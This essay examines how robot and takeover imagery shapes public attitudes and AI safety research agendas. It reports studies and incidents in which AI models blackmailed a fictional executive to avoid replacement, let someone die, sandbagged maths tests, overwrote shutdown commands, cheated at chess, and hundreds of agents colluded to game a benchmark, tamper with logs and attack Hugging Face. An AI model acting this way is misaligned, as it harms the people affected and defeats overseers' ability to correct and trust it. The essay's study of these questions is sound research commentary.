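A human-like appearance can also make AI more appealing. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2025 in which 868 people in Germany talked to a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to "Kai", which had a human avatar and a warm manner, and others to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and kept to the facts. People who talked to Kai felt more strongly that someone was present, and this feeling was associated with better opinions of the chatbot.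 The effects were modest, and the name, picture and manner all changed together, so we can't tell how much the avatar contributed. In a separate experiment with 862 people, who only read about a chatbot, machine-like wording increased trust instead.

A few sentences of explanation may weaken the idea that AI is conscious. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports a test of several definitions of AI. The two most effective ones made people more aware that AI detects patterns in data and less inclined to think of it as sentient. About a fifth of participants said their understanding of AI had changed. The test doesn't show how long the new understanding lasts, particularly after people watch films like *The Terminator*.

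### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

If talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms, as some argue, people who hear about extinction should care less about problems such as bias. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in experiments published in 2025. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that participants who read existential-risk narratives became more concerned about catastrophic risks but no less concerned about current harms.

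Hoes and Gilardi's result is the best available evidence against the simplest version of the crowding-out argument. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the survey by Nader and colleagues, in which people who found the films realistic were less likely to say that AI could replace jobs (54%, compared with 69% of those who found them unrealistic) or carry out surveillance (45%, compared with 59%). Nader and colleagues asked what AI can do, and someone who thinks surveillance by AI is unlikely may still find it alarming. Hoes and Gilardi also assigned the narratives to participants, so differences between film fans and other people can't explain their result.

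People can be concerned about many harms at once, but research money is limited. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. A funding agency could neglect those harms even if all its staff remained concerned about them. To detect this, an experiment would have to ask the staff to divide a fixed budget.

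### Officials and wealthy donors

American defence officials mention the Terminator freely, and Reynolds (2023) collected examples in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 2016 General Paul Selva, the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum" and wondered how anyone would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors built Terminators that made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

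Reynolds worries that such language encourages an arms race and hides the more ordinary uses of military AI, such as processing data and helping people choose targets. But the Pentagon projects he cites, Project Maven and a programme to connect command systems, were both about collecting and analysing data. The Terminator doesn't seem to have dominated these projects, even if it dominated the officials' thinking. Work may simply have used a film that everybody knew to explain a worry about China and Russia.

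People can therefore use the same image to support opposite policies. Campaigners invoke killer robots to argue for a ban, while Work invoked Terminators to argue that America must not fall behind. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter studied the campaigners by interviewing leading advocates and taking part in key events. She did so because scholars often claim that popular culture influences global policy but rarely observe the process.

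Press reports said that a *Mission: Impossible* film had added to President Biden's concern about AI before he signed his 2023 executive order, which has since been revoked. He was apparently worried already, though the film may have made him more willing to sign. These reports are much weaker evidence of influence than the meetings and memos that connect *WarGames* with Reagan's directive.

Private donors also have favourite stories. Nautilus reports that Bill Gates, Sergey Brin and Jeff Bezos all named formative works of science fiction. Bezos chose Banks's Culture series, set in a utopia that powerful AIs often run. Elon Musk, who paid for the first large grants programme in AI safety, named SpaceX landing platforms after starships from the same books, which portray superintelligent machines as friendly. His liking for the series doesn't establish why he gave the money, and he may also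 have seen films that portray AI as hostile, such as *The Terminator*.

### From opinions to grants

Nobody seems to have measured whether changes in opinion caused by images affect research grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats the effects on funding, expertise and institutional priorities as open questions. The experiments record what people think shortly after seeing a picture or reading a text. That opinion would change research only if it lasted, reached someone with a budget and changed that person's decision.

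A foundation could test whether images of AI influence its own reviewers by adding a short AI takeover scene to a random half of the copies of a set of proposals and comparing the scores. Reviewers might score proposals with the scene higher because it made the danger clear, or lower because it embarrassed them. Either result would be better evidence of how images shape research agendas than another survey of the public.

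Public opinion may not be the main way these images affect research agendas. When Cave and colleagues surveyed people in Britain, 61.8% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and one replied, "Who is going to ask me?" Voters may have some influence over a government institute's budget, but a private foundation doesn't need their approval. Much of the money for AI safety comes from a few such donors, and no one has studied how they react to these images.

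## Whether sudden takeover shapes what safety researchers model and test

Nobody has surveyed AI safety researchers about the films they watch, but their threat models and experiments are public. A threat model describes what could go wrong and the steps leading to it, so that researchers know what to look for or prevent. Many of these models end in a sudden takeover, and even researchers who find the humanoid robot ridiculous take them seriously. Sudden takeover is therefore the popular image most likely to have steered safety research, if any has.

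### Fast and slow ways to lose control

In the standard sudden scenario, which owes most to Bostrom, a superintelligent system has a harmless-sounding goal such as making paperclips. It hides its intentions until nobody can stop it, then takes whatever it needs. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls such a catastrophe "decisive" and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 defined a catastrophe as a single decisive event rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum. Ord described climate change as a gradual process, so he knew that some dangers are slow, and he may just have wanted a precise term. But anyone who takes his definition literally can't count a slow decline as an existential catastrophe, whatever the evidence for it.

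*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent version. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a series of AI systems that speed up its research. By January 2027, one of them, Agent-2, can triple the pace at which the company improves its algorithms. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to copy itself and avoid detection, but the team can't tell whether it would. In one of the story's two endings, the company discovers that a later system has the wrong goals and shuts it down. In the other, the race continues until AI takes over.

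Kokotajlo and colleagues explain how they wrote the story, which lets us look for fiction's influence on it. They worked forward one period at a time, scrapped the result and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it engaging, and his co-authors credit him with "the fun parts of the story". By their account, they made the forecast first and deliberately added the storytelling afterwards. Familiar plots could still have entered through the exercises, because people improvising a crisis will use the stories they know.

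The scenario has also changed for reasons unrelated to films. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts two rivals only a month behind OpenBrain, because by early 2026 several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead.

Some safety researchers had rejected the sudden scenario years earlier. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) described a "stereotyped image" of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He thought failure would probably look different. In the first part of his alternative, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, at the expense of things they can't. A company might, for example, raise its customer satisfaction scores without serving anyone better. His alternative is only partly gradual, because in the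 second part training produces systems that try to expand their influence, and these can eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

Kasirzadeh's slow scenario is an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. Her example is set in 2040, after AI has worsened misinformation, cybercrime, surveillance and unemployment. A cyberattack cuts the power on three continents, markets crash, people riot and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. She calls this a perfect storm, and explains that a disaster film released in 2000 popularized the expression. Even this slow catastrophe has a climax, which makes it easier to tell as a story. The systems theory she uses gives another reason for one, since a weakened network can fail all at once.

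In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without a sudden takeover or a hostile AI. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff will lose to companies that don't. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits then have less reason to listen to their citizens.

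People might notice and ask the government to share out the profits. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that this would make people dependent on the state just as they were losing their influence over it. Eventually, people might be unable to get enough resources to live, even though every AI system had done what its owner asked.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both slow scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest or political conflict. The criticism is fair, since society declines quietly in both, but slightly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues explain why efforts to resist might fail, and Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries. Oddly, the sudden scenario in *AI 2027* includes a protest by 10,000 people in Washington.

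### What researchers would measure

The two scenarios lead to very different research:

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers study | An AI system, preferably before its release | Economies, governments and cultures that contain many AI systems |
| Warning signs | The system deceives people, resists shutdown or can copy itself | AI accounts for more of the economy, of companies' major decisions and of what people read and watch |
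| Useful comparison | The same system under different instructions | Countries or industries that adopt AI at different speeds |
| Time needed | Often days | Often years |
| Who would respond | A central authority that controls advanced AI development | Many regulators who share information |

Experiments on scheming closely follow the steps of a sudden takeover. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reviews them. A machine planning a takeover would need to know when people were testing it, and researchers have examined whether models can tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations. It would also need to hide its abilities, and in one study a model did worse at mathematics after learning that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. Finally, it would need to avoid being switched off, and some models overwrote a shutdown command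 that arrived while they were working through a set of problems.

In this order, the experiments look like scenes from a film. They also follow from the instrumental convergence argument, because a capable agent whose goals conflict with ours would have a reason to take each step. So the takeover scenario has shaped how researchers design experiments, but we can't tell from the experiments whether researchers got the scenario from an argument or from fiction.

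The experiments would be better evidence of the popular image's influence if they shared a feature with it that the argument doesn't require. The best candidate is the number of machines. Skynet and Colossus are single systems, while the argument applies just as well to thousands of interacting agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) reports that the vast majority of safety research has dealt with one AI system, often with one human. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* reviewed 80 papers that three leading companies published between January 2022 and July 2024, and found none specifically about making interactions between AI systems safe.

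However, researchers also have practical reasons to study one system at a time, since it is cheaper and the results are easier to interpret. Kasirzadeh adds that discussions of decisive catastrophe developed around reinforcement learning, whose basic model is an agent acting in an environment. A student who learned that model would start with a single agent even without having seen popular images of AI takeover.

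### How much work each scenario receives

Kulveit and colleagues say that two kinds of scenario, deliberate misuse and abrupt takeover, have motivated most work on existential risk from AI, including research on keeping models honest and tests for dangerous capabilities. They know the field well, but they don't count how much of the work fits this description, and they have an interest in describing the new research topic they propose as neglected.

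80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, provides the closest thing to a headcount. Its *How to make a difference* estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, compared with tens on many other risks, but doesn't give a separate figure for gradual loss of control. However, 80,000 Hours lists power-seeking AI as a core problem and gradual disempowerment only as an emerging priority. Its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, which it marks as exploratory, names just four places to do relevant research. One of them, Coefficient Giving, is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.

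These figures suggest a large imbalance, but "alignment and control" is much broader than sudden takeover. A way to make models follow instructions reliably would be useful in either scenario, even if Kulveit and colleagues are right that it wouldn't be enough to prevent a gradual loss of control. The imbalance is also only within the part of the field that worries about catastrophe. Most of the peer-reviewed safety papers that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted had nothing to do with either scenario.

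Recent surveys of AI risk give slow scenarios more attention. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) has about 14 pages on misalignment, including the treacherous turn, and about as many on systemic risks, most of them accumulative. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents gradual loss of control as a flowchart in which companies adopt capable AI widely, people lose their jobs, and eventually they can't afford what they need to survive. The flowchart shows that risk analysts can break a slow catastrophe into steps, as they would a fast one, though it is much harder to test whether those steps would happen.

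That difficulty could explain most of the imbalance without any influence from films. But some of the measurements that Kulveit and colleagues suggest would be fairly easy to start, such as estimating how much popular writing comes from AI or tracking how often companies let AI spend money without supervision. If researchers had the money and data for this work but still didn't do it, the difficulty of measurement would no longer be enough to explain the imbalance.

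The choice of scenario matters in practice even among people who worry about the same outcome. According to *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post about extreme concentrations of power, people often work on measures that would help with only one of several threat models. For example, a rule that made it harder for a company director to stage a coup might do nothing to stop voters from gradually losing influence.

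### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study, from June 2025, may show the influence of films, because its plot could easily be a film's. The study followed a test of Claude Opus 4, then the company's flagship model. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) describes both.

In the earlier test, researchers gave Claude access to the emails of a fictional company. The emails showed that the company was about to replace Claude and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The researchers encouraged Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its response, and left it no real options except accepting its replacement or attempting blackmail. In most runs, it threatened to reveal the affair.

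Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers in various simulated situations. In one, a model could blackmail a fictional executive over an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Nolan calls 79% the lowest rate, but VentureBeat reports rates from 65% to 96% for models that faced both a conflict of goals and the threat of replacement. Nolan lists only one model from each of five developers, so a model not on the list may have had the lower rate.

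In a more extreme version, the models could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most did when they faced both pressures. Anthropic called this set-up "extremely contrived".

Some features of the study follow from the threat model of scheming, in which a system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Others mainly add drama:

| Feature | Does the threat model require it? | A plainer version |
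|---|---|---|
| The system has a goal and can act on it | Yes | The same |
| Its goal conflicts with the company's, or the company plans to replace it | Yes, or some similar obstacle | A manager cancels its project |
| A harmful act would help it | Yes | It could falsify a report |
| Nobody tells it to do harm | Yes | The same |
| The harmful act is blackmail over an affair | No | It conceals an error in the accounts |
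| It has only two real options | No | It can also object, wait or ask for advice |
| It can let someone die | No | It can cause a financial loss |

The plot resembles *2001: A Space Odyssey* more than *The Terminator*. In Kubrick's film, too, the computer discovers that people intend to disconnect it and turns on them. But the researchers may have had good reasons for choosing such a plot. Almost everybody agrees that blackmail is wrong, so nobody can dismiss the result as a disagreement about what counts as bad behavior. The outcomes are also easy to count because there are only two options.

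Because of these choices, percentages such as Claude's 96% measure only how often a model resorted to blackmail in one carefully arranged situation. Anthropic acknowledged that real workplaces usually offer better alternatives. The figure could still influence the research agenda if readers took it as an estimate of how often an AI office assistant would blackmail its boss.

Later work in this series is less like a film. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports cases of models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling and coaching whistleblowers. A model could do some of these things without trying to protect itself. The move to behaviours such as mislabelling suggests that the researchers' interest did not depend on a takeover plot.

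### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at Britain's AI Security Institute, think scheming research has repeated mistakes psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s when they tried to teach apes human language. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as a child, and she learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which looked like a new phrase for something she had no word for. Francine Patterson reported that a gorilla called Koko had learned more than 1,000 signs.

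Another psychologist, Herbert Terrace, began with similar hopes for a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. But he recorded Nim's exchanges with his trainers and counted the signs. After many hours of watching the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. The simplest explanation was that he kept signing until somebody gave him what he wanted. After Terrace published his results, funders withdrew from the field.

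Summerfield and colleagues see four similar weaknesses in research on scheming: researchers rely too much on anecdotes, often lack hypotheses and control conditions, leave their theory unclear, and describe their results in exaggerated terms. Their best example of an anecdote is the story that GPT-4 hired a TaskRabbit worker and falsely told him it was blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

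The criticism about control conditions bears most directly on popular images. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the results of many studies are alarming because of the cover story. A model told both to finish its task and to let someone switch it off may sometimes do one and sometimes the other. They compare it to a model told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another is better, which might waver in the same way without anyone considering it a threat to humanity.

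Experimenters could test directly how an image affects research by giving models the same conflict in a frightening version and a dull one, then asking safety researchers who didn't know about the comparison how important each result was. If the models behaved the same way in both versions but the researchers rated the result from the frightening one as much more important, the framing would be influencing their judgement. If the models behaved worse in the frightening version, perhaps because they had learned such plots from fiction, the framing would be affecting the results as well.

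Summerfield and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to researchers' genuine concern, which makes it tempting to over-interpret bad behaviour, and to a close-knit community in which a few people write most of the papers. They don't claim that films caused the weaknesses. In their account, newspapers bring up Skynet later, when they report the findings. Summerfield and colleagues also say that scheming may well be possible, and they want better experiments because the risk deserves to be taken seriously.

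Defenders of the experiments have a good answer to part of this criticism, which is that a single case can show that something is possible. Some of the researchers claimed no more than that. When models played chess against a strong program, for instance, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often cheated, but they object that the study also counted merely unexpected moves as hacks. Researchers who study scheming also usually publish their data and code, so other people can check their results much more easily than they could check Koko's signing.

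The two sides also disagree about how to describe a machine's behaviour. LawAI, in a legal commentary on Anthropic's study, argues that the transcripts leave little doubt that the models' harmful acts weren't innocent mistakes. It claims that the threat of replacement best explains what the models did, not that they have real intentions. Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster on stage without being one. LawAI's reading may explain the experiment well. The actor comparison matters when someone uses the experiment to predict what a model will do in other settings, because only evidence from those settings can show whether the prediction is right.

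### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No researcher had scripted the attack. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, describes the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI trying to work out what had happened.

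The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that about 1,200 of them were supposed to work separately but communicated on an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

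Parts of this incident resemble a film about a machine uprising, since hundreds of agents made secret plans, broke into a company and tried to falsify the record. But the incident involved no robots, and as far as the investigators could tell, the agents didn't try to gain power over people. At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the plan malicious.

The episode doesn't fit a gradual loss of control very well either. It lasted days, and the agents exceeded their authority, whereas the systems in *Gradual Disempowerment* mostly do as they are told. The closest match is probably Karnofsky's 2016 example of a program that tampers with the sensor reporting its reward. Christiano's warning about systems that pursue what people can measure also fits. Both men reasoned from how training works, so the incident supports the view that people can use arguments to identify dangers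 that are missing from the popular images.

It also shows what researchers can miss by studying one system at a time. A test of a single agent could have revealed a tendency to cheat, but not what would happen once hundreds of agents shared their discoveries. If the picture of a lone superintelligence helped discourage researchers from studying groups of agents, it did some harm here, but the cost and difficulty of such experiments would also have discouraged them.

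The criticisms in *Lessons from a Chimp* also apply to the investigation. The investigators inferred from messages and recorded reasoning that the agents wanted to understand the scoring program. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were fake, so relying on any single transcript is risky. Critics also complained that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms on the investigators, though METR says OpenAI made no redactions important to its conclusions apart from those the report mentions. The attack is much better established than the motive. It is also stronger evidence than the blackmail study that agents will exceed their authority in practice, because nobody had designed the test to make them attack Hugging Face.

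### After the incident

OpenAI was not the only company with such problems. The Decoder, a news site, reports that METR has recorded 44 incidents at leading AI developers. These include agents doing things their users hadn't wanted, escaping from a test environment and making up results. We can't tell how common such behaviour is without also knowing how often agents did their work without trouble.

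METR has asked AI companies to track incidents systematically and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review the investigations, with access to run the models involved and study their training data. Investigators would start from something an agent had actually done and look for its cause, whereas the researchers in the blackmail study started from a danger they already had in mind and built a situation in which it could occur.

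The proposal concerns how researchers should study misbehaviour, and it would change the agenda lastingly only if new grants and projects followed. If the attack led to more work on groups of agents and on tampering with scores, that would suggest researchers had responded to what happened. More tests of whether a single model would resist shutdown, if they were the main result, would suggest that researchers had fitted the attack into a story they already knew.

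Even excellent investigations of incidents would leave out much of the gradual scenario. A company that hands its hiring decisions to an obedient AI system has no incident to report, and neither does a ministry that lets one draft its laws. Researchers who choose their problems from a list of incidents will therefore study disobedient agents, and could miss a loss of control in which every agent obeys.

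## Why the robot and takeover images of AI persist

AI researchers have complained about robot pictures for years, and newspapers still print them. The takeover story has lasted too, although Christiano was already criticising its standard form in 2019. The history of Haeckel's embryos suggested six conditions that help a picture to survive criticism, and the two images of AI meet different ones:

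| Condition | Humanoid robot | Sudden takeover |
|---|---|---|
| It fills a gap | Met | Met |
| It is easy to copy | Met | Met |
| It is useful to experts and the public alike | Partly met | Met |
| An attack on it looks like an attack on a cause | Not met | Partly met |
| Its home is away from the people who could correct it | Met | Not met |
| People forget past criticism | Not met | Not met |

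The robot image seems to persist because of how people buy and sell pictures, and the takeover story because people with opposing aims all find it useful. These explanations are judgements rather than measurements.

### Why editors keep choosing robots

Software has no obvious appearance. A journalist writing about a bank's new credit-scoring program could print a diagram of the algorithm, but few readers would understand it, and it wouldn't show the people who can't get a loan. A photograph of a machine that contains AI, such as a drone, shows little of the AI. With a picture of a robot, readers can at least see at a glance that the article is about AI. The Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, written by a journalist who admits to having used pictures of robots and blue computer code, explains that AI is hard to depict.

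Stock libraries, which license ready-made pictures for a fee, make pictures of robots easy to find. In December 2021, a search for "artificial intelligence" on Getty Images, one of the largest libraries, returned 27,901 pictures. That number measures the supply of pictures, not how many showed robots or how often newspapers printed them.

People who make stock pictures seldom know who will buy them. They earn little from each sale and need their work to appear near the top of search results, so it makes sense to copy what already sells, such as a white robot or a glowing brain on a blue background. They label the picture "artificial intelligence", often with the help of software that suggests keywords. A picture editor searches for the same words and buys one of the first results. Once the picture appears on a prominent news site, search engines rank it highly, and the next maker and the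 next editor see it.

In *Microstock images of artificial intelligence*, Romele and Severo call this reliance on editing software, keywords and search engines "algorithmization" and argue that it exploits the people who make the pictures. The robot image can persist even if nobody involved believes that AI looks like a robot. Textbook authors copied Haeckel's embryo drawings partly because other textbooks already contained them, and search rankings also spread robot images because they are already common, but much faster.

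The institutions that publish experts' work need pictures, even though the robot is less useful to experts than Haeckel's grid was to biology teachers. The cover of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020) shows a face made of digital particles and a circuit board, from a stock library that Getty owns. The European Commission illustrated a web page about its guidelines for trustworthy AI with a robotic hand reaching for a human one, after Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*. The experts who wrote the texts probably didn't choose these pictures. Russell can refuse an interview with a newspaper that wants to print a Terminator, but he doesn't choose the newspaper's pictures.

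Hardly anyone sees the robot image as a cause to defend. Even Getty has no particular attachment to it. *From Humanoid to Human* (Michalska, 2022), an article on Getty's own website, contrasts the AI villains of popular films with the widespread, less dramatic use of AI by organisations. Journalists and academics repeat the criticism every year, so people haven't forgotten it. A picture can evidently stay in use despite well-known objections if it is still the quickest one to find before a deadline.

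### Attempts to replace the robot

The Better Images of AI project offers free alternative pictures, which artists contribute under Creative Commons licences (Better Images of AI, 2023). Its guide to choosing and making pictures of AI is for journalists, communications officers, educators and activists. Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge led the publicly funded research behind the guide, and LSE's article on AI imagery encouraged other researchers to contribute. The year-long study included roundtables and workshops with more than 100 experts from technology, the media, education, policy and the arts.

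There is some evidence of uptake. AI4Media, a European research network, added 14 pictures to the library by commissioning three artists and holding an open call. They show aspects of AI that pictures of robots leave out, such as human labour and the extraction of natural resources. Wageningen University & Research's *How to depict artificial intelligence?* suggests searching for words that relate to other aspects of one's work. A scientist who uses AI to study wheat diseases could search for "wheat" to avoid pictures of robots. The Reuters Institute article and Wodecki's *AI's image problem* use the same collage from the library, in which mirrors reflect human figures.

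But all of these people were writing about pictures of AI, so they had a special reason to choose carefully. Ordinary news stories are a better test. In *Anthropic says 'evil AI' stories were responsible for Claude's blackmail attempts*, Leistner (2026) reported for Euronews that Anthropic blamed fiction for its model's behaviour. A picture of the Terminator would have suited the story, but the article shows Anthropic's website and logo on a computer screen. One article proves little, but it suggests another way robot images could become less common. AI now has products, companies and executives to photograph, and an editor may choose those pictures without having heard of the guide.

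Image generators could help keep the robot images in circulation. When given only the prompt "Artificial Intelligence", DALL·E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, produced pictures very similar to the usual search results. It had learned from captioned pictures on the internet, including the stock robots. Adobe's stock library began selling AI-generated pictures the same year, so a generated robot could end up in a library and later help train another generator. However, the DALL·E 2 test was informal, and the model is now old. Generators can also produce a more specific picture on request, such as a nurse checking a scan, so they may mainly repeat the cliché for people who give vague prompts.

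Real robots also sustain the image. In October 2022, a humanoid robot artist called Ai-Da appeared before the House of Lords. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb recalls claims that "she" had "fallen asleep" when the machine powered down. Companies now sell humanoid robots, and a photograph of one misleads people only when it illustrates an article about something else, such as credit scoring.

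### Who finds the takeover story useful

Nobody has seen a machine more capable than all of humanity, so anyone who wants to explain the danger has to imagine a scene. The takeover story provides one and takes a single sentence to tell: people build a clever machine, it turns on them, and they can't switch it off. A gradual loss of control takes longer to explain, because one has to say a good deal about wages and taxes first.

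People who warn about AI use the takeover story to get attention. Kokotajlo and his co-authors, for example, asked a blogger to make *AI 2027* more engaging. Critics use the story to ridicule them, as Andreessen did when he linked people who warn about AI to the Terminator. Companies can benefit too, as Belsunces Gonçalves argued.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shows how a company can use the sense that AI is dangerous while distancing itself from stories of AI takeover. In January 2026, according to Leistner, he called advanced AI a "civilisational challenge" and wrote of a possible "country of geniuses in a data centre". *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* quotes him advising people to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way" as well as believing that doom is inevitable. He may be entirely sincere, but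 this position is also convenient for a company that wants customers to see its systems as powerful and manageable.

Criticising the takeover story can look like dismissing the danger, which puts some critics in a similar position to the German professors who disliked Haeckel's drawings but didn't want to help Brass. The similarity is limited, though. Christiano publicly criticised the sudden scenario because he was worried that AI might go wrong in other ways, and *Gradual Disempowerment* criticised it for the same reason.

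Unlike the robot, the takeover story also reaches people through safety researchers, who write some of its best-known versions and can correct them whenever they like. This makes the story more open to criticism, but also much more likely to influence their research.

### The stories experts miss

In interviews in the summer of 2020, Chubb and her colleagues asked 25 scholars who study AI and its future which stories about AI were common and which were missing. The interviewees, one of whom spoke of a "story crisis", thought the common stories were too extreme, with AI as either a "silver bullet" for political problems or a robot that takes people's jobs. They wanted more stories about AI in science, education, art and culture, and about who gains and who loses from it.

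Everyday stories about AI get less attention because they are dull. As one interviewee told Chubb, "no-one likes a boring story". Another pointed out that the vivid thought experiments in books by Bostrom and Tegmark make artificial general intelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it poses the greatest risk. A third suggested replacing the word "AI" in a story with "software" to see whether the story still makes sense. A story about software longing to become a real boy fails this test, but one about software refusing a disabled man his benefits passes easily.

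The interviews show which stories people who study AI believed were missing, but the researchers didn't count the stories in circulation. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT made everyday uses of AI a common subject for journalists. The preference for drama probably hasn't changed, though. If the stories are missing because audiences find them boring, asking writers for more won't help much unless somebody makes them interesting.

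### Models that learn from stories about AI

Popular images of AI may change how AI behaves, whereas Haeckel's grid of embryo drawings had no effect on embryos, even though schools taught from it. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, including novels, film summaries and essays about machines that betray people. The models could learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave.

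Turner (2025), in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, argued that text about misaligned AI might already be making models misaligned, meaning that their goals or behaviour differ from what their developers intended. He suggested that a model that learns to predict a blog post about powerful AI having bad goals might become more likely to adopt such goals itself. He asked researchers to build a dataset to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then get a company to try the best ones on a large scale.

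The effect could work through role-play. A language model continues a text the way similar texts usually continue. In many stories in its training data, an AI resists when it learns that its operators will shut it down, so the model may continue a text about a shutdown the same way.

A model can also act on a description of a behaviour without seeing an example of it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model trained on statements that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent makes Pangolin. When the prompt identified it as Latent's AI, the model answered in German.

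Research papers can have the same effect as fiction. According to Transformer, Anthropic found that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's own experiments, probably because its training data included the published transcripts. Popular images may therefore be only part of the problem, since a well-meant safety paper may give a model a more precise example of bad behaviour to follow than *The Terminator* does.

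Turner noticed that many kinds of misbehaviour in current models closely match what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, or researchers may look only for what they expect to find. The predictions may also have helped to cause the behaviour. Turner told Transformer that this last idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

### Adding and removing text about AI

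Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) carried out the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), each trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents. These documents described AI systems behaving badly in one version's training text and behaving well in the other's.

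The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad option. In one, which Claude wrote from a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' aims or secretly loyal to the AI's own aims. The added documents covered the situations in about two-thirds of the questions, so the researchers could use the rest to check whether the models had learned anything more general.

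The table shows how often each version chose the bad option:

| Training text | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to new situations. The documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that didn't carry over. However, when Tice and colleagues added such documents only in the last tenth of this training, the model chose the bad option 67% of the time in situations the documents covered and 60% of the time in others. The effect seems to depend on when a model reads the documents as well as how many there are.

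Before releasing a model, companies train it further to make it helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues did this on a modest scale and found that some of the differences remained. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version that had read ordinary text chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the version that had read about good behaviour. Even the version that had read about bad behaviour throughout its training ended up behaving better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier to correct later.

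These models were much smaller than commercial ones, and choosing between two options is very different from having tools and a task to finish. Each version also had only one full training run because the runs were expensive, so we don't know how much the results would vary across runs.

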